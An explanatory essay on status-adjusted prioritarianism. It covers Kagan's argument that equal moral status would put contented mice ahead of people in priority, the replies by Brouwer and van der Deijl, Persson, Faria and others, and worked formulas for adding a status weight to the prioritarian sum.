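# Status-adjusted prioritarianism: giving priority to the worse off among beings of unequal moral status

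## Welfare, moral status and priority to the worse off

Status-adjusted prioritarianism is a family of principles for ranking outcomes. It combines prioritarianism, the view that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is, with the view that some beings count more than others because they have a higher moral status. The name is a descriptive label, not the name of an established theory. The philosopher Shelly Kagan sketched several principles of this kind in a 2019 book on animal ethics but left them unfinished.

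Suppose someone can give a small benefit either to a person who lives in comfort or to a mouse, and the benefit would improve either life by the same amount. The mouse is worse off. If the two have the same moral status, priority to the worse off seems to put the mouse first, and most other mice ahead of most people. Kagan and others answer that the strength of a being's claim to priority should depend on its status. Assessing this answer requires distinguishing how well each is doing, how well each could do, and how much each counts morally.

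### Welfare, standing and status

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a being's life goes for that being, and its usual symbol is w. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists of, but for questions of priority it matters more how its units are defined. In *Equality or Priority?*, the lecture that drew philosophers' attention to prioritarianism, Derek Parfit (1995) stipulated that each extra unit is a roughly equal benefit however well off the recipient is. Someone who rises from 99 to 100 gains as much as someone who rises from 9 to 10. Units of welfare therefore differ from units of money or food, which usually do more for those who have little. The stipulation is needed to ask whether an equal benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. The choice between the person and the mouse needs the same stipulation across species, which is a strong assumption, and Parfit thought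 such figures falsely precise even for people.

A being's capacity for welfare is the range between the worst and the best life it can have. Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020), in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, a critical essay on Kagan's book, report his view that a person's life generally contains a larger and more valuable set of goods than a mouse's, including deeper relationships and more valuable knowledge. If so, a mouse whose life is excellent for a mouse may still have less welfare than a person whose life is going rather badly.

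A being has moral standing, which is all or nothing, if it counts morally in its own right. Its moral status is how much, or in what way, it counts, and neither its welfare nor its capacity for welfare settles this. Status may come in degrees. If it does, s can represent it, with a typical human adult at 1 and an animal of lower status at, say, 0.1. The practical effect of a status of 0.1 depends on how s enters the formula for priority, which it can do in several ways.

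Many philosophers hold that standing requires sentience, the capacity for experience and feeling. Kagan also gives a large role to agency, though his reviewers disagree about how large. Jeff Sebo, reviewing Kagan's *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), takes him to hold that either sentience or agency is enough for standing. Brouwer and van der Deijl read him as making agency both necessary and sufficient, where an agent is anything that has preferences and acts on them. On that reading, a computer such as HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* could have standing without feeling anything, which Kagan accepts. Brouwer and van der Deijl reply that if preferences are merely patterns of behaviour, a thermostat has them too.

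Kagan also distinguishes "person" from "human". He uses "person" to mean an advanced agent of any species, so there could in principle be persons who are not human, and some humans are not persons.

The main dispute about moral status is whether there is more than one. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, an overview of his book, Kagan uses "unitarianism" for the view that people and animals share a single moral status, so that similar harms and benefits count equally whoever undergoes them. Hierarchy is the view that people have a higher status than animals, and some animals a higher status than others. Both camps accept that animals have moral standing, and Kagan applies neither label to someone who denies it. He avoids the word "egalitarianism" because philosophers already use it for the claim that equality of welfare has value. Unitarianism and egalitarianism are independent views. A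 unitarian gives a mouse's pain the same weight as an equal pain in a person, but may still see nothing bad in mice having less welfare than people.

As Sebo explains, a unitarian can rescue a drowning person before a drowning mouse because the person has more welfare at stake. Rescue cases are therefore a poor test of hierarchy, since unitarians and hierarchists can agree about them for different reasons. A better test holds the size of the benefit fixed, as in the choice between the comfortable person and the mouse.

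Kagan's general argument for hierarchy begins with the premise that the features underlying moral standing come in degrees. He adds that, unless something special prevents it, a being with more of those features should count for more. A unitarian can reject this second premise while granting that minds vary enormously, by treating the relevant features as a requirement for standing that a being either meets or fails to meet. Kagan knows that readers may take hierarchy to excuse the way humans now treat animals, which he calls "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions". He holds that animals count for less than people do, but for far more than people ordinarily acknowledge.

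### Priority as a formula

The standard illustration of prioritarianism, which involves only humans, comes from Thomas Nagel's 1977 Tanner Lecture, *The Justification of Equality*. Nagel imagined a parent of two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful disability. The family can move to an expensive city, where the disabled child would get special treatment and schooling but the neighbourhood would be unpleasant and dangerous for the healthy child, or to a semi-rural suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Nagel stipulated that the healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city, which would make the disabled child "only less miserable". He still thought it more urgent to benefit the disabled child, though he allowed that other considerations might outweigh this urgency.

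In Parfit's numerical version of the case, the healthy child's welfare is 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, while the disabled child's is 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. The totals are 30 for the city and 34 for the suburb, so a utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare, would choose the suburb. Parfit thought there was a good reason to hesitate, which he called the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are."

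Matthew Adler and Nils Holtug, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), give the view its usual mathematical form. A utilitarian scores an outcome with N individuals as

w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N,

whereas a prioritarian scores it as

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N),

where the priority function g is strictly increasing and strictly concave. "Strictly increasing" means that more welfare always yields a higher value of g, so a benefit counts for something even when it goes to the best-off person alive. "Strictly concave" means that the curve bends over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* put this in terms of slope: as welfare rises, the slope of g falls. Take g to be the square root. A rise from 9 to 10 then adds about 0.16 to the score, and a rise from 99 to 100 only about 0.05, although both are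 the same benefit to the person who receives it.

Prioritarianism is therefore a family of rankings, one for each choice of g, and the choice of curve matters. The table applies three common curves to Parfit's numbers. Its last column compares the one unit at stake for the disabled child with the average of the five units at stake for the healthy child.

| Priority function | City (20, 10) | Suburb (25, 9) | Higher score | Weight of the disabled child's unit |
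|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (utilitarian sum) | 30 | 34 | Suburb | 1 |
| Square root of w | 7.634 | 8.000 | Suburb | 1.5 |
| Natural logarithm of w | 5.298 | 5.416 | Suburb | 2.4 |
| −1/w | −0.1500 | −0.1511 | City | 5.6 |

The healthy child stands to gain five units from the suburb and the disabled child one from the city, so the city wins only if the disabled child's unit weighs more than five times as much. The square root and the logarithm fall short. The curve −1/w passes, barely. (That its scores are negative does not matter, since only their order counts.)

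For positive levels of welfare w, the slope of g in all three cases is proportional to w to the power −γ, where γ measures the strength of priority. The value of γ is 0.5 for the square root, 1 for the logarithm and 2 for −1/w, and on Parfit's figures the verdict changes at about 1.88. At γ = 2, a small benefit to someone at 10 counts four times as much as the same benefit to someone at 20. The formula does not settle whether that is too much priority, which is a moral question. Parfit said that "we must simply use our judgement" to decide how large a benefit to the better off must be to outweigh a benefit to the worse off.

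Because the formula is additive, the number of beneficiaries also matters. Nagel imagined a third child, also healthy and happy, and held that helping the disabled child would still be more urgent. That urgency remains in a prioritarian sum in the sense that the weight on each unit is unchanged. But if a second healthy child has the same five units at stake, the scores under −1/w become −0.200 for the city and about −0.191 for the suburb, so the suburb now scores higher. Nagel himself was uneasy about ignoring numbers altogether.

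Prioritarians can give priority to those who are worse off over their whole lives or to those who are worse off at a particular time. Parfit drew this distinction but mostly set it aside. Adler and Holtug use lifetime welfare. The choice matters more when individuals have very different lifespans, as a person and a mouse do. Over whole lives, the mouse may be worse off simply because it has fewer days in which anything good can happen to it.

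### Rival views of distribution

Prioritarianism is a claim about the moral importance of welfare, though it is easily mistaken for a claim about resources that utilitarians also accept. Money usually does more good for the poor than for the rich, so utilitarians have reason to redistribute it, but this is an empirical generalisation with exceptions. Parfit states the analogous prioritarian claim about welfare: "utility has diminishing marginal moral importance". Because this is a moral claim, it holds even where the worse-off person is harder to help.

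Egalitarians, in the sense used here, think it bad in itself that some are worse off than others. In Nagel's case they too have a reason to choose the city, where the gap between the children is 10 units instead of 16. But suppose the healthy child, at 25 in the suburb, fell to 9 through an accident that did not benefit the other child. The inequality would vanish, and an egalitarian must count that as an improvement in one respect. Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection. A prioritarian would see only a loss, because the Priority View is concerned with each person's absolute level. Parfit compared this to the way people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived below them.

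Prioritarians and egalitarians can still rank all outcomes the same way. Adler and Holtug cite a theorem that any prioritarian ranking can also be produced by subtracting some measure of inequality from total welfare. A prioritarian and an egalitarian who accept the same ranking then differ in the reasons they give for it.

Sufficientarians care above all that everyone has enough. In the version that Adler and Holtug discuss, individuals below a threshold have absolute priority over those above it, and above the threshold equal benefits count equally. If the threshold is 15 in Nagel's case, the family must move to the city, however much the healthy child would gain from the suburb. If it is 5, both children have enough in either place, so the family should move to the suburb, where total welfare is greater.

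### Three conditions on a ranking

Three formal conditions help to show what prioritarians commit themselves to. Each concerns a list of welfare levels, one for each individual.

Anonymity is the condition that an outcome's value depends only on how many individuals are at each welfare level, not on who they are. Under anonymity, an outcome with Ann at 9 and Ben at 3 is just as good as one with Ben at 9 and Ann at 3. Utilitarians and prioritarians both accept this condition.

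Prioritarianism satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle, and utilitarianism does not. The principle requires that moving welfare from a better-off to a worse-off individual improve the outcome, as long as the recipient gains exactly what the giver loses, the gap between them shrinks and nobody else is affected. Adler and Holtug's example starts with four people at 10, 2, 25 and 5. If three units move from the first to the second, the levels become 7, 5, 25 and 5. The total is 42 both times, so a utilitarian is indifferent. With any strictly concave g, the second list scores higher because the three units add more value at the recipient's lower level than they subtract at the giver's higher level.

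Separability means that which of two outcomes is better does not depend on individuals whom the choice leaves unaffected. The prioritarian formula satisfies it because an unaffected individual contributes the same term to both sums. Rules that weight people by rank can violate it. Adler and Holtug describe one that gives the worst off of three people a weight of 3, the next a weight of 2 and the best off a weight of 1. Suppose that a policy would raise Able from 50 to 54 and lower Baker from 100 to 90, while leaving Rick unaffected. If Rick is at 70, the weighted total rises from 390 to 392, so the rule ranks the policy as an improvement. If Rick is at 10, the total falls from 230 to 228, so the rule ranks the policy as a change for the worse. Many find it strange that the ranking should depend on Rick's welfare when the policy affects only Able and Baker. Parfit made a similar complaint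 about average utilitarianism, under which the case for having a child today could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

Most work on prioritarianism considers only people. Adler and Holtug's entry, for example, takes the relevant population to be "all human persons". They concede that leaving out animals is problematic and call the extension to animals a topic of great importance for future research, but they do not attempt it. The extension looks simple for a unitarian, who can add the animals' welfare levels to the sum and leave g unchanged. Kagan grants unitarians this advantage. A believer in hierarchy has to rework the principle itself, and Kagan says he offers at best a sketch of how to do that.

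## Why equal status seems to put mice ahead of people

Kagan's main argument for hierarchy is that the unitarian's simple extension of distributive principles to animals absurdly favours mice and most other animals over people. He calls this the argument from distribution.

### The steps of the argument

Kagan starts with a case about people, in which men are extremely well off and women extremely badly off. He would find this "tremendously troubling" quite apart from its effect on total welfare, according to *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks* (Crummett 2021), a critique of his argument. Egalitarians, prioritarians and sufficientarians would each have their own reason to put the women first. So would desertists, who think welfare should match what people deserve, because women deserve no less than men. Kagan thinks his argument works whichever of these principles one accepts.

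Brouwer and van der Deijl reconstruct the argument in seven steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Many animals, even those whose lives go fairly well, have much less welfare than people.
2. If unitarianism and any of the four distributive principles are true, this difference is a serious moral concern, perhaps more serious than inequality among people.
3. If it is a serious concern, people must devote a large share of their resources to improving the lives of small animals.
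4. It is deeply implausible that people must do this.
5. So either unitarianism is false or all four distributive principles are.
6. The distributive principles are not all false.
7. So unitarianism is false.

Kagan thinks unitarians need the first premise to explain why a rescuer should save a drowning person before a drowning mouse. The premise may look like the easiest to deny, since nobody has measured the welfare of a mouse. But a unitarian who escaped the argument by claiming that mice and people are about equally well off would lose most of that explanation. The person's longer life expectancy would still be some reason to save them, but it also means that the mouse is worse off over its whole life.

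The second premise applies unitarianism to distribution. If a small number of people had ordinary human lives and a vast number had no more welfare than a mouse, most people who care about distribution would be appalled. Kagan argues that they should be just as appalled by the world as it is if mice have the same status as people.

Kagan then argues that unitarians who value equality should favour policies that move resources from people in general to mice, snakes, birds, frogs and perhaps flies. He admits that there may not be much anyone can do for a mouse, but suggests that people could leave out expensive cheeses for mice, seeds for birds and carrots for rabbits. He calls it "an absurd conclusion" that they must do so.

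A unitarian could accept all this and give up the distributive principles, since unitarianism alone gives no extra weight to the worse off. Ingmar Persson (1993), in *A Basis for (Interspecies) Equality*, shows this with a case from Peter Singer, who defends the equal consideration of interests. One patient has already lost a leg and is about to lose a toe. Another is about to lose a leg. There are only enough medical supplies to treat one of them, and equal consideration favours the second patient, who has more to lose. Persson allows that this may be the right choice. But the same principle would favour a better-off patient whose gain was only slightly larger, however much better off that patient already was. Anyone who finds this troubling wants a further principle of distribution, and Kagan addresses his argument to unitarians who want one.

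### Earlier versions in McMahan and Vallentyne

Brouwer and van der Deijl credit the idea behind the argument to Jeff McMahan and Peter Vallentyne, but neither used it the way Kagan does.

In *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* (1996), McMahan asked whether human beings born with very severe cognitive impairments have a claim to special compensation. Parfit's Priority View seems to give them one, because their welfare is low in absolute terms: they cannot have deep personal relations, creative achievement or the higher forms of knowledge. McMahan objected that animals with comparable capacities must then have the same claim, because their welfare is limited in the same way. Restricting the principle to humans would be arbitrary. Yet he wrote that no one believes animals are entitled to compensation for their inferior natural endowments, except possibly the philosopher J. M. E.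 McTaggart, who is said to have let his cat keep his favourite armchair because he pitied it for being a cat.

McMahan also noticed an ambiguity in Parfit's statement that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. If "people" means human beings, Parfit may have chosen the word for convenience. If it means persons, the principle implicitly excludes both animals and the most severely impaired humans.

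Vallentyne raised the problem for equality in a 2005 article, *Of Mice and Men*. According to the philosopher Catia Faria's blog post for the Uehiro Centre, *If you're an egalitarian, how come you're a speciesist?*, he called the implication that people should transfer a significant amount of resources to animals the "Problematic Conclusion". In an interview published in 2007, *Answers to Five Questions on Normative Ethics*, he attributed moral standing to every animal that already has the capacity for well-being, so he could not avoid the conclusion by denying that animals count.

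Vallentyne also said in the interview that, as far as equality is concerned, all measures of equality give absolute priority to benefits for individuals who remain below the average over benefits for those above it. This helps explain why equality is so demanding once animals are included. Animals vastly outnumber people, and if they have as little welfare as Kagan supposes, the average welfare of animals and people together must be close to the animals' level, with nearly every person above it. Vallentyne did limit the demand. He held that equality need only be promoted sufficiently, that rights constrain how anyone may promote it, and that it never requires making someone worse off when this helps nobody else.

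McMahan and Vallentyne both kept the distributive principles and proposed measuring how fortunate a being is by comparing its welfare with some standard, so a dog with little welfare may still be doing well. Kagan, unlike them, took the problem as evidence about moral status.

### A mouse at 9 and a human at 10

Suppose that the best life a mouse can have has a welfare of 10, and the best human life a welfare of 100. A certain mouse is at 9 and a certain human at 10. Someone can raise either of them by one unit. For a utilitarian the choice makes no difference, since the total rises by one either way. With a square-root priority function, the mouse's gain is worth

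√10 − √9 ≈ 0.162,

and the human's gain is worth

√11 − √10 ≈ 0.154.

A unitarian prioritarian should therefore help the mouse. The mouse starts lower, so the choice of curve affects only the size of the difference. The mouse already has nearly the best life open to it, while the human has a tenth of what a human life can offer. Neither fact affects the result, because the formula depends on how much welfare each has, not on how much each could have.

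Egalitarians reach the same verdict, because helping the mouse closes the one-unit gap, while helping the human widens it to two. Sufficientarians face an odder result. If an adequate life requires a welfare of 15, the human falls short but could in principle be raised to that level. The mouse could never reach it, so even a mouse with a perfect life would always count as deprived.

With the square root, the mouse's gain in this example is worth only about five per cent more than the human's, and the human would come first if they could gain 1.06 units instead of one. Raising the human from 10 to 100 would add 6.84 to the score, about 42 times as much as perfecting the mouse's life. The mouse's advantage is larger when the person is better off, and its one-unit gain is worth nearly three times as much as the same gain for someone at 80.

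### Two complaints about the result

Crummett points out that Kagan's remarks support two different complaints against unitarianism. The first is the practical complaint that unitarians who care about distribution would have to move resources to mice on a huge scale. The second is that the situation of mice is not unjust. Kagan says he cannot take seriously the idea that "the mere fact that mice are worse off than us is morally problematic". He could make this second complaint even if nobody could help mice.

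Prioritarians do not object to inequality as such, so they would not call the gap between mice and people unjust. A version of the second complaint still applies to them, because they think the mouse has a strong distributive claim. If a mouse and a fairly comfortable person could gain the same amount, a unitarian prioritarian would see a strong reason to benefit the mouse. The example of the mouse at 9 concerns this claim, since it stipulates equal gains. In practice the gains are rarely equal, and Brouwer and van der Deijl think unitarians have good answers about such cases. They accept that the low welfare of animals may be a serious moral concern, but deny that people must therefore spend heavily on small animals.

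### Bednets, cheese and the size of the benefit

Their first answer is that people can often gain much more than mice. Suppose that $10 will buy either a malaria net for a person or an expensive cheese for a mouse, and that nothing else at that price would do more for either. The cheese may make a large difference within the narrow range of a mouse's welfare, but the net can still provide a much larger benefit in absolute terms. If the person is not too much better off than the mouse, a prioritarian should buy the net.

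How far this answer succeeds depends on how much priority we give to the worse off. The table shows how many units a person must gain to match the mouse's rise from 9 to 10.

| Priority function | Person at 10 | Person at 50 | Person at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (utilitarian sum) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square root of w | 1.05 | 2.32 | 2.93 |
| Natural logarithm of w | 1.11 | 5.56 | 8.89 |
| −1/w | 1.25 | 62.5 | 640 |

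Someone at risk of malaria who is otherwise badly off can easily meet the figures in the first column. With mild priority, a comfortable person can often meet the others too. But comfortable people cannot meet them under the curve −1/w, the only one of the three on which Nagel's family should move to the city, given Parfit's figures. A person at 80 would need to gain 640 units to match one unit for the mouse, but can gain only 20 before reaching the top of the human range. Prioritarians who want strong priority among people therefore cannot rely on the size of human benefits to keep mice from coming first.

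The number of mice also matters. Brouwer and van der Deijl compare one person with one mouse, but $10 might help several mice. Suppose the net raises the person from 10 to 20 and the same money could raise each of a group of mice from 9 to 10. The net adds 1.31 to the score on the square-root curve and helping each mouse adds 0.162, so nine mice outweigh the person. Priority only partly explains this, since even a unitarian utilitarian would favour the mice once there were eleven of them.

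People may also be capable of greater suffering than mice, because they remember past pain and anticipate future pain much more. The worst human lives may therefore be worse than any mouse's. Crummett makes the same point about the worst-off humans and animals. If this is right, a prioritarian should often put people in extreme distress first. But it is uncertain, because memory and foresight can also relieve suffering, as when a patient knows that the pain will end in an hour. Even if people can suffer more, mice would still take priority over people who are not suffering whenever the gains were equal.

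The remaining answer is that mice are hard to help. They may enjoy cheese, but putting it out for them could disturb their habitat. People can do little to lengthen a mouse's life and cannot teach it to enjoy art. Making mice safer may harm other animals. Mice also cannot explain what they want, so it is often unclear which interventions would improve their lives. To these observations, Brouwer and van der Deijl add the principle that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what cannot be done.

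This argument seems right about wild mice today, but it is weaker for animals that people already house and feed, because their keepers know a good deal about what makes their lives better or worse. Better knowledge could also weaken it for wild animals. Brouwer and van der Deijl treat farming separately. They think animal welfare would improve significantly if people stopped eating animals, and they do not think it is too demanding to ask people to stop actively causing harm. Kagan can hardly disagree, since he suggests his hierarchical theory would probably require vegetarianism and an end to hunting for pleasure.

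Brouwer and van der Deijl also find it surprising that Kagan objects to a moral theory for demanding too much. In his first book, *The Limits of Morality*, he defended consequentialism against that charge and argued that people should change their lives instead of denying that they fall short. They conclude that people may well have to do much more for animals than they do now.

These practical answers do not address Kagan's second complaint. People may gain more than mice, suffer more and be easier to help, so a choice between a person and a mouse seldom involves equal benefits, but the mouse's distributive claim could still be strong if the benefits were equal. This is why Crummett can accept the practical answers and still find it intuitively absurd to regard the distribution between humans and mice as objectionable. He therefore treats the second complaint as Kagan's real argument, though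 he later doubts that the intuition shows anything about status.

Brouwer and van der Deijl also doubt that their reply about larger human benefits works for sufficientarians. They suggest that egalitarians who value welfare as well as equality can accept a wider gap in return for a large enough gain in welfare, and that desertists could say something similar. They do not explain why sufficientarianism is different, but the reason may be that if individuals below the threshold have absolute priority, the size of a benefit to someone above it is irrelevant. With the threshold at 15, one more unit for the mouse at 9 would outrank any improvement in the life of a person at 20. A sufficientarian who cared only about lifting individuals over the threshold would avoid this result, since no mouse can cross it, but would have no reason to help mice.

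### Accepting priority for animals

Several philosophers deny that priority for animals is absurd. Persson, for example, holds that justice requires all beings for whom life can be good or bad to have lives as equal in value as possible, unless they deserve something different. He argues that nobody deserves anything, because what people do intentionally depends on desires and abilities that can be traced back to genes and early influences they did nothing to bring about. Animals likewise did nothing to be born into their species. He concludes that justice requires equality between species as well as within them.

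Persson admits that he cannot prove his initial claim that only desert could make unequal lives just. He also denies that justice is all that matters. Making people worse off would serve equality just as well as making animals better off, so he adds a principle of benevolence that favours better lives over worse ones. He says the two principles together are indistinguishable in practice from giving priority to the worse off. In the case of the mouse at 9, benevolence is neutral because the gains are equal, and justice favours the mouse. His chapter appeared in *The Great Ape Project* and is mainly about chimpanzees, gorillas and orang-utans, whose claims many readers will find easier to accept. But he is strongly tempted to ascribe consciousness to at least all vertebrates, which include mice.

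Pacheco Faria's *Equality, Priority and Nonhuman Animals* (2014) argues that egalitarians and prioritarians must both reject speciesism, the unjustified favouring of one species over others, and give priority to animals because animals are the worst off. In the Uehiro Centre post, Faria compares an egalitarian who leaves out some of those who can have welfare to a utilitarian who maximises it only on Wednesdays. She also rejects the objection that this view demands too much of people. She sees no reason to expect the correct moral theory to be undemanding, and attributes the size of the sacrifice to how far the world is from the best it could be.

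Some defenders of equal status for animals draw far-reaching practical conclusions. Horta (2016), in *Egalitarianism and Animals*, argues that egalitarianism requires people to stop exploiting animals and to assist them, including those in need of aid in the wild. He argues that it gives people reasons to do so beyond those that other non-speciesist views provide. The organisation Animal Ethics draws similar conclusions from prioritarianism. It estimates that people kill 80 billion land vertebrates and between one and three trillion fish each year, many of them after lives of terrible suffering on farms. It concludes that a consistent prioritarian should become vegan, encourage others to do the same and work against speciesism.

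Wild animals have a claim because they are badly off, whether or not people are to blame. Most die soon after birth, from hunger, predation and other causes, before much good can happen to them. Animal Ethics therefore thinks that people should help them wherever they can do so without causing more harm than good. Faria agrees that most wild animals have lives not worth living, though this conclusion depends on a disputed estimate of how much these animals suffer.

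In a prioritarian sum, a larger benefit to someone better off can outweigh a smaller benefit to someone worse off. With the square root function, two units for the human at 10 count for more than one unit for the mouse at 9. Animal Ethics therefore overstates its case when it says that helping worse-off animals would be more important even if the same resources could do more for humans. That is true only if priority is very strong, the difference in welfare is very large or the extra benefit to humans is fairly small.

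These authors' main examples are animals that are suffering, often so badly that their lives contain more bad than good. It does not seem absurd to relieve a caged hen before giving a small treat to a comfortable person, and someone who thinks hens have a lower status could agree. Kagan's argument, however, is about animals whose lives are going well and who have little welfare only because of what they are. To answer it, the defenders of equal status have to give priority to the contented mouse as well. Persson's premises commit him to that. Sebo (2019) says he is prepared to accept the consequences of unitarianism in general, and distrusts the intuitions that make them look unacceptable.

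Nils Holtug, Adler's co-author on the encyclopedia entry, belongs less clearly in this group. Animal Ethics cites his *Equality for Animals* (2007) when it argues that the ability to feel is the relevant criterion for moral consideration. This criterion supports including animals in a distributive principle, but it does not settle how strong their claims are compared with people's.

### Why Kagan changes the principle

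If priority for contented mice is unacceptable, a unitarian might give up distributive principles altogether. But then nothing beyond the size of the benefits would favour the women in Kagan's example over the men, or the disabled child in Nagel's. Kagan thinks that is too much to give up. He also denies that it would remove the problem for unitarianism. When a person and an animal have the same amount of welfare at stake, he is inclined to think it better to help the person, and this judgement about the value of their welfare does not rely on any distributive principle.

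According to Sebo, Kagan argues that every attempt to show that unitarian principles do not really favour mice either has implausible implications for people or brings in hierarchy by making an interest count for more or less depending on whose it is. If a prioritarian made the curve g almost straight, for example, mice would hardly ever come first, but the poorest people would also lose nearly all their priority, because the same curve applies to them. A separate, flatter curve for animals would avoid this, but only by treating like interests differently.

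Another option is to count animals' welfare but exclude animals from distributive principles. One of Faria's readers argued that only those who can take part in social cooperation have a claim to a share of its benefits. Faria answered that many animals already take part passively, because people force them to bear some of the burdens. Kagan makes a more general objection: if distribution matters for people's welfare, he finds it hard to see why it should become "utterly irrelevant" for animals. He also rejects a rule on which distributive claims arise only between members of the same species, because he sees no clear reason for it.

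He therefore prefers to keep animals within the principle and make the strength of their claims depend on their status. He could then say that the ordinary difference in welfare between mice and people is not in itself unfair, but that a mouse that is badly off even for a being of its status still has a distributive claim.

Whether this is better than accepting priority for mice depends on what the adjusted principles imply in other cases. In places Kagan writes as though the argument from distribution were decisive. Ouyang (2024), in *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism*, reads the argument more charitably, as a strong reason against unitarianism that other considerations could outweigh. That reading fits Kagan's method in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, where he expects every position on animals to have some troubling implications and recommends tentatively accepting the one that is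 most attractive overall.

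## How status can enter the priority formula

In *Hierarchy and the Value of Outcomes*, the fourth chapter of his 2019 book, Kagan requires any version of the Priority View that takes account of status to give an animal a weaker distributive claim than a person with the same amount of welfare. A mouse at welfare level 9 should therefore have a weaker claim than a person at 9. But a person at 10 or 80 also has a weaker claim than a person at 9, so the condition does not determine how the mouse compares with them, and a formula is needed.

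Kagan sketches several ways of adjusting distributive principles and thinks the details remain uncertain, which he illustrates with "some problems for the modified version of the priority view". The formulas below are reconstructions, not Kagan's own. They introduce a number for status into the standard prioritarian sum, and their problems may not be the ones he has in mind.

### Two things status might change

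Kagan thinks status affects the value of outcomes in two ways. It affects distributive claims, that is, how much extra weight a being gets for being badly off. It also affects the value of welfare, meaning how much a unit of a being's welfare adds to the goodness of an outcome. One formula he discusses for this second effect multiplies a being's welfare by its status. In its summary of his lectures, the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *2016 Lectures* page likewise describes animals as differing from people in the moral significance of "their goods and bads", as well as in their rights.

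Whether status affects the value of welfare is a separate question from whether it affects claims to priority. A utilitarian who gives no weight to distribution could think that a unit of welfare is worth less in a mouse than in a person. Someone else could value it equally in both, yet deny that being badly off gives a contented mouse any special claim. Lloyd (2021) separates the two questions in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, a critique of Kagan. He calls the view that a harm to a human is worse than an equally severe harm to a lower animal, even when distributive justice is not at issue, "simple axiological hierarchy", and he treats hierarchy in distributive principles as a further commitment.

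A unitarian may object that both adjustments violate the principle of equal consideration of interests. Kagan replies that this begs the question, because he and the unitarian disagree about whether like interests have the same weight. Prioritarians also need to state the principle carefully, because they already give equal benefits unequal weight when the recipients are at different levels. A unitarian prioritarian has to say that the weight of a benefit may depend on the recipient's level but not on its status.

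### Four ways to add status to the sum

The formulas below use the curves introduced earlier, whose slope at welfare w is w^(−γ). The curves require welfare to be positive, and lives worse than nothing raise separate problems.

These formulas also require status to be more than a ranking. It must be meaningful to say that a mouse's status is a tenth of a person's, not merely that it is lower. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan writes possible statuses as 1, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1, but he uses the numbers only to illustrate how many levels there could be, and he expects a workable morality to have about half a dozen at most.

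The two obvious places for s are outside the priority function and inside it, where it can either multiply or divide welfare. The table lists these possibilities, and its last column gives the value of a small benefit per unit of welfare.

| Formula | Contribution of one being to the sum | Value of a benefit, per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | g(w) | w^(−γ) |
| Outside weight | s × g(w) | s × w^(−γ) |
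| Inside weight | g(s × w) | s^(1−γ) × w^(−γ) |
| Division only | g(w/s) | s^(γ−1) × w^(−γ) |
| Relative level | s × g(w/s) | s^γ × w^(−γ) |

The last column follows from how far a one-unit benefit moves a being along the curve and how steep the curve is at that point.

With the outside weight, a one-unit benefit moves the being from w to w + 1, and s then multiplies the result. With the inside weight, the being's position on the curve is s × w, so the same benefit moves it only s units. The slope there is (s × w)^(−γ), or s^(−γ) × w^(−γ). Multiplying this by s gives s^(1−γ) × w^(−γ).

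If we instead divide welfare by status, one unit of welfare moves the being 1/s units along the curve, or ten units for a mouse whose status is 0.1. The slope at w/s is s^γ × w^(−γ), and multiplying it by 1/s gives s^(γ−1) × w^(−γ). The relative level is the same formula multiplied by s, which cancels the 1/s and leaves s^γ × w^(−γ).

In every row, the value of a benefit is therefore the ordinary prioritarian weight, w^(−γ), times some power of status, s. With these curves, the power of s is also exact for large benefits, because multiplying everyone's welfare by a fixed factor multiplies all differences in g by a single factor.

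In the earlier example, the mouse is at 9 and the human is at 10. Suppose the mouse has a status of 0.1 and the human has a status of 1. Because the human's status is 1, the human's figures are the same on every formula.

| | γ = 1/2 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human at 10, any formula | 0.316 | 0.100 | 0.0100 |
| Mouse at 9, unadjusted | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.0123 |
| Mouse, outside weight | 0.0333 | 0.0111 | 0.00123 |
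| Mouse, inside weight | 0.105 | 0.111 | 0.123 |
| Mouse, division only | 1.05 | 0.111 | 0.00123 |
| Mouse, relative level | 0.105 | 0.0111 | 0.000123 |

Only figures in the same column are comparable, because each column uses a different curve. (Those for γ = 1/2 are about twice the earlier ones for the square root, whose slope is half of w^(−1/2). Doubling a curve changes no ranking.)

Without any adjustment, the mouse comes slightly ahead of the human in every column. The outside weight and the relative level put the human first in every column, while the inside weight does so only at γ = 1/2 and division only at γ = 2. At γ = 1, neither the inside weight nor division changes the mouse's claim. The inside weight makes that claim stronger than it would be if the mouse had equal status to the human when γ is above 1, and division does the same when γ is below 1.

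### How a lower status can strengthen a claim

The inside weight is meant to weaken the mouse's claim but here strengthens it. It reduces the mouse's welfare to reflect its status before the priority function is applied, which looks like the natural way to combine priority with hierarchy. At γ = 2, this gives the mouse a claim of 0.123, about twelve times the human's. If the two had equal status, the mouse's claim would be only about 1.2 times the human's, so the adjustment makes it about ten times stronger.

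The mouse's welfare shrinks from 9 to 0.9, and a benefit of one unit shrinks to 0.1, which weakens the mouse's claim. But the mouse now appears much worse off, and at γ = 2 the curve is a hundred times steeper at 0.9 than at 9. The benefit is a tenth as large but gets a hundred times the weight, so its value is ten times greater.

At γ = 1 the curve is only ten times steeper at the lower point, so the two effects cancel. This is because the curve is then the natural logarithm, and the logarithm of s × w is the logarithm of s plus the logarithm of w. Status therefore adds a constant to the score, which benefits to the mouse don't change. At γ = 1/2 the curve is about three times steeper, which is too little to make up for the smaller benefit, so the mouse's claim is weaker, as intended.

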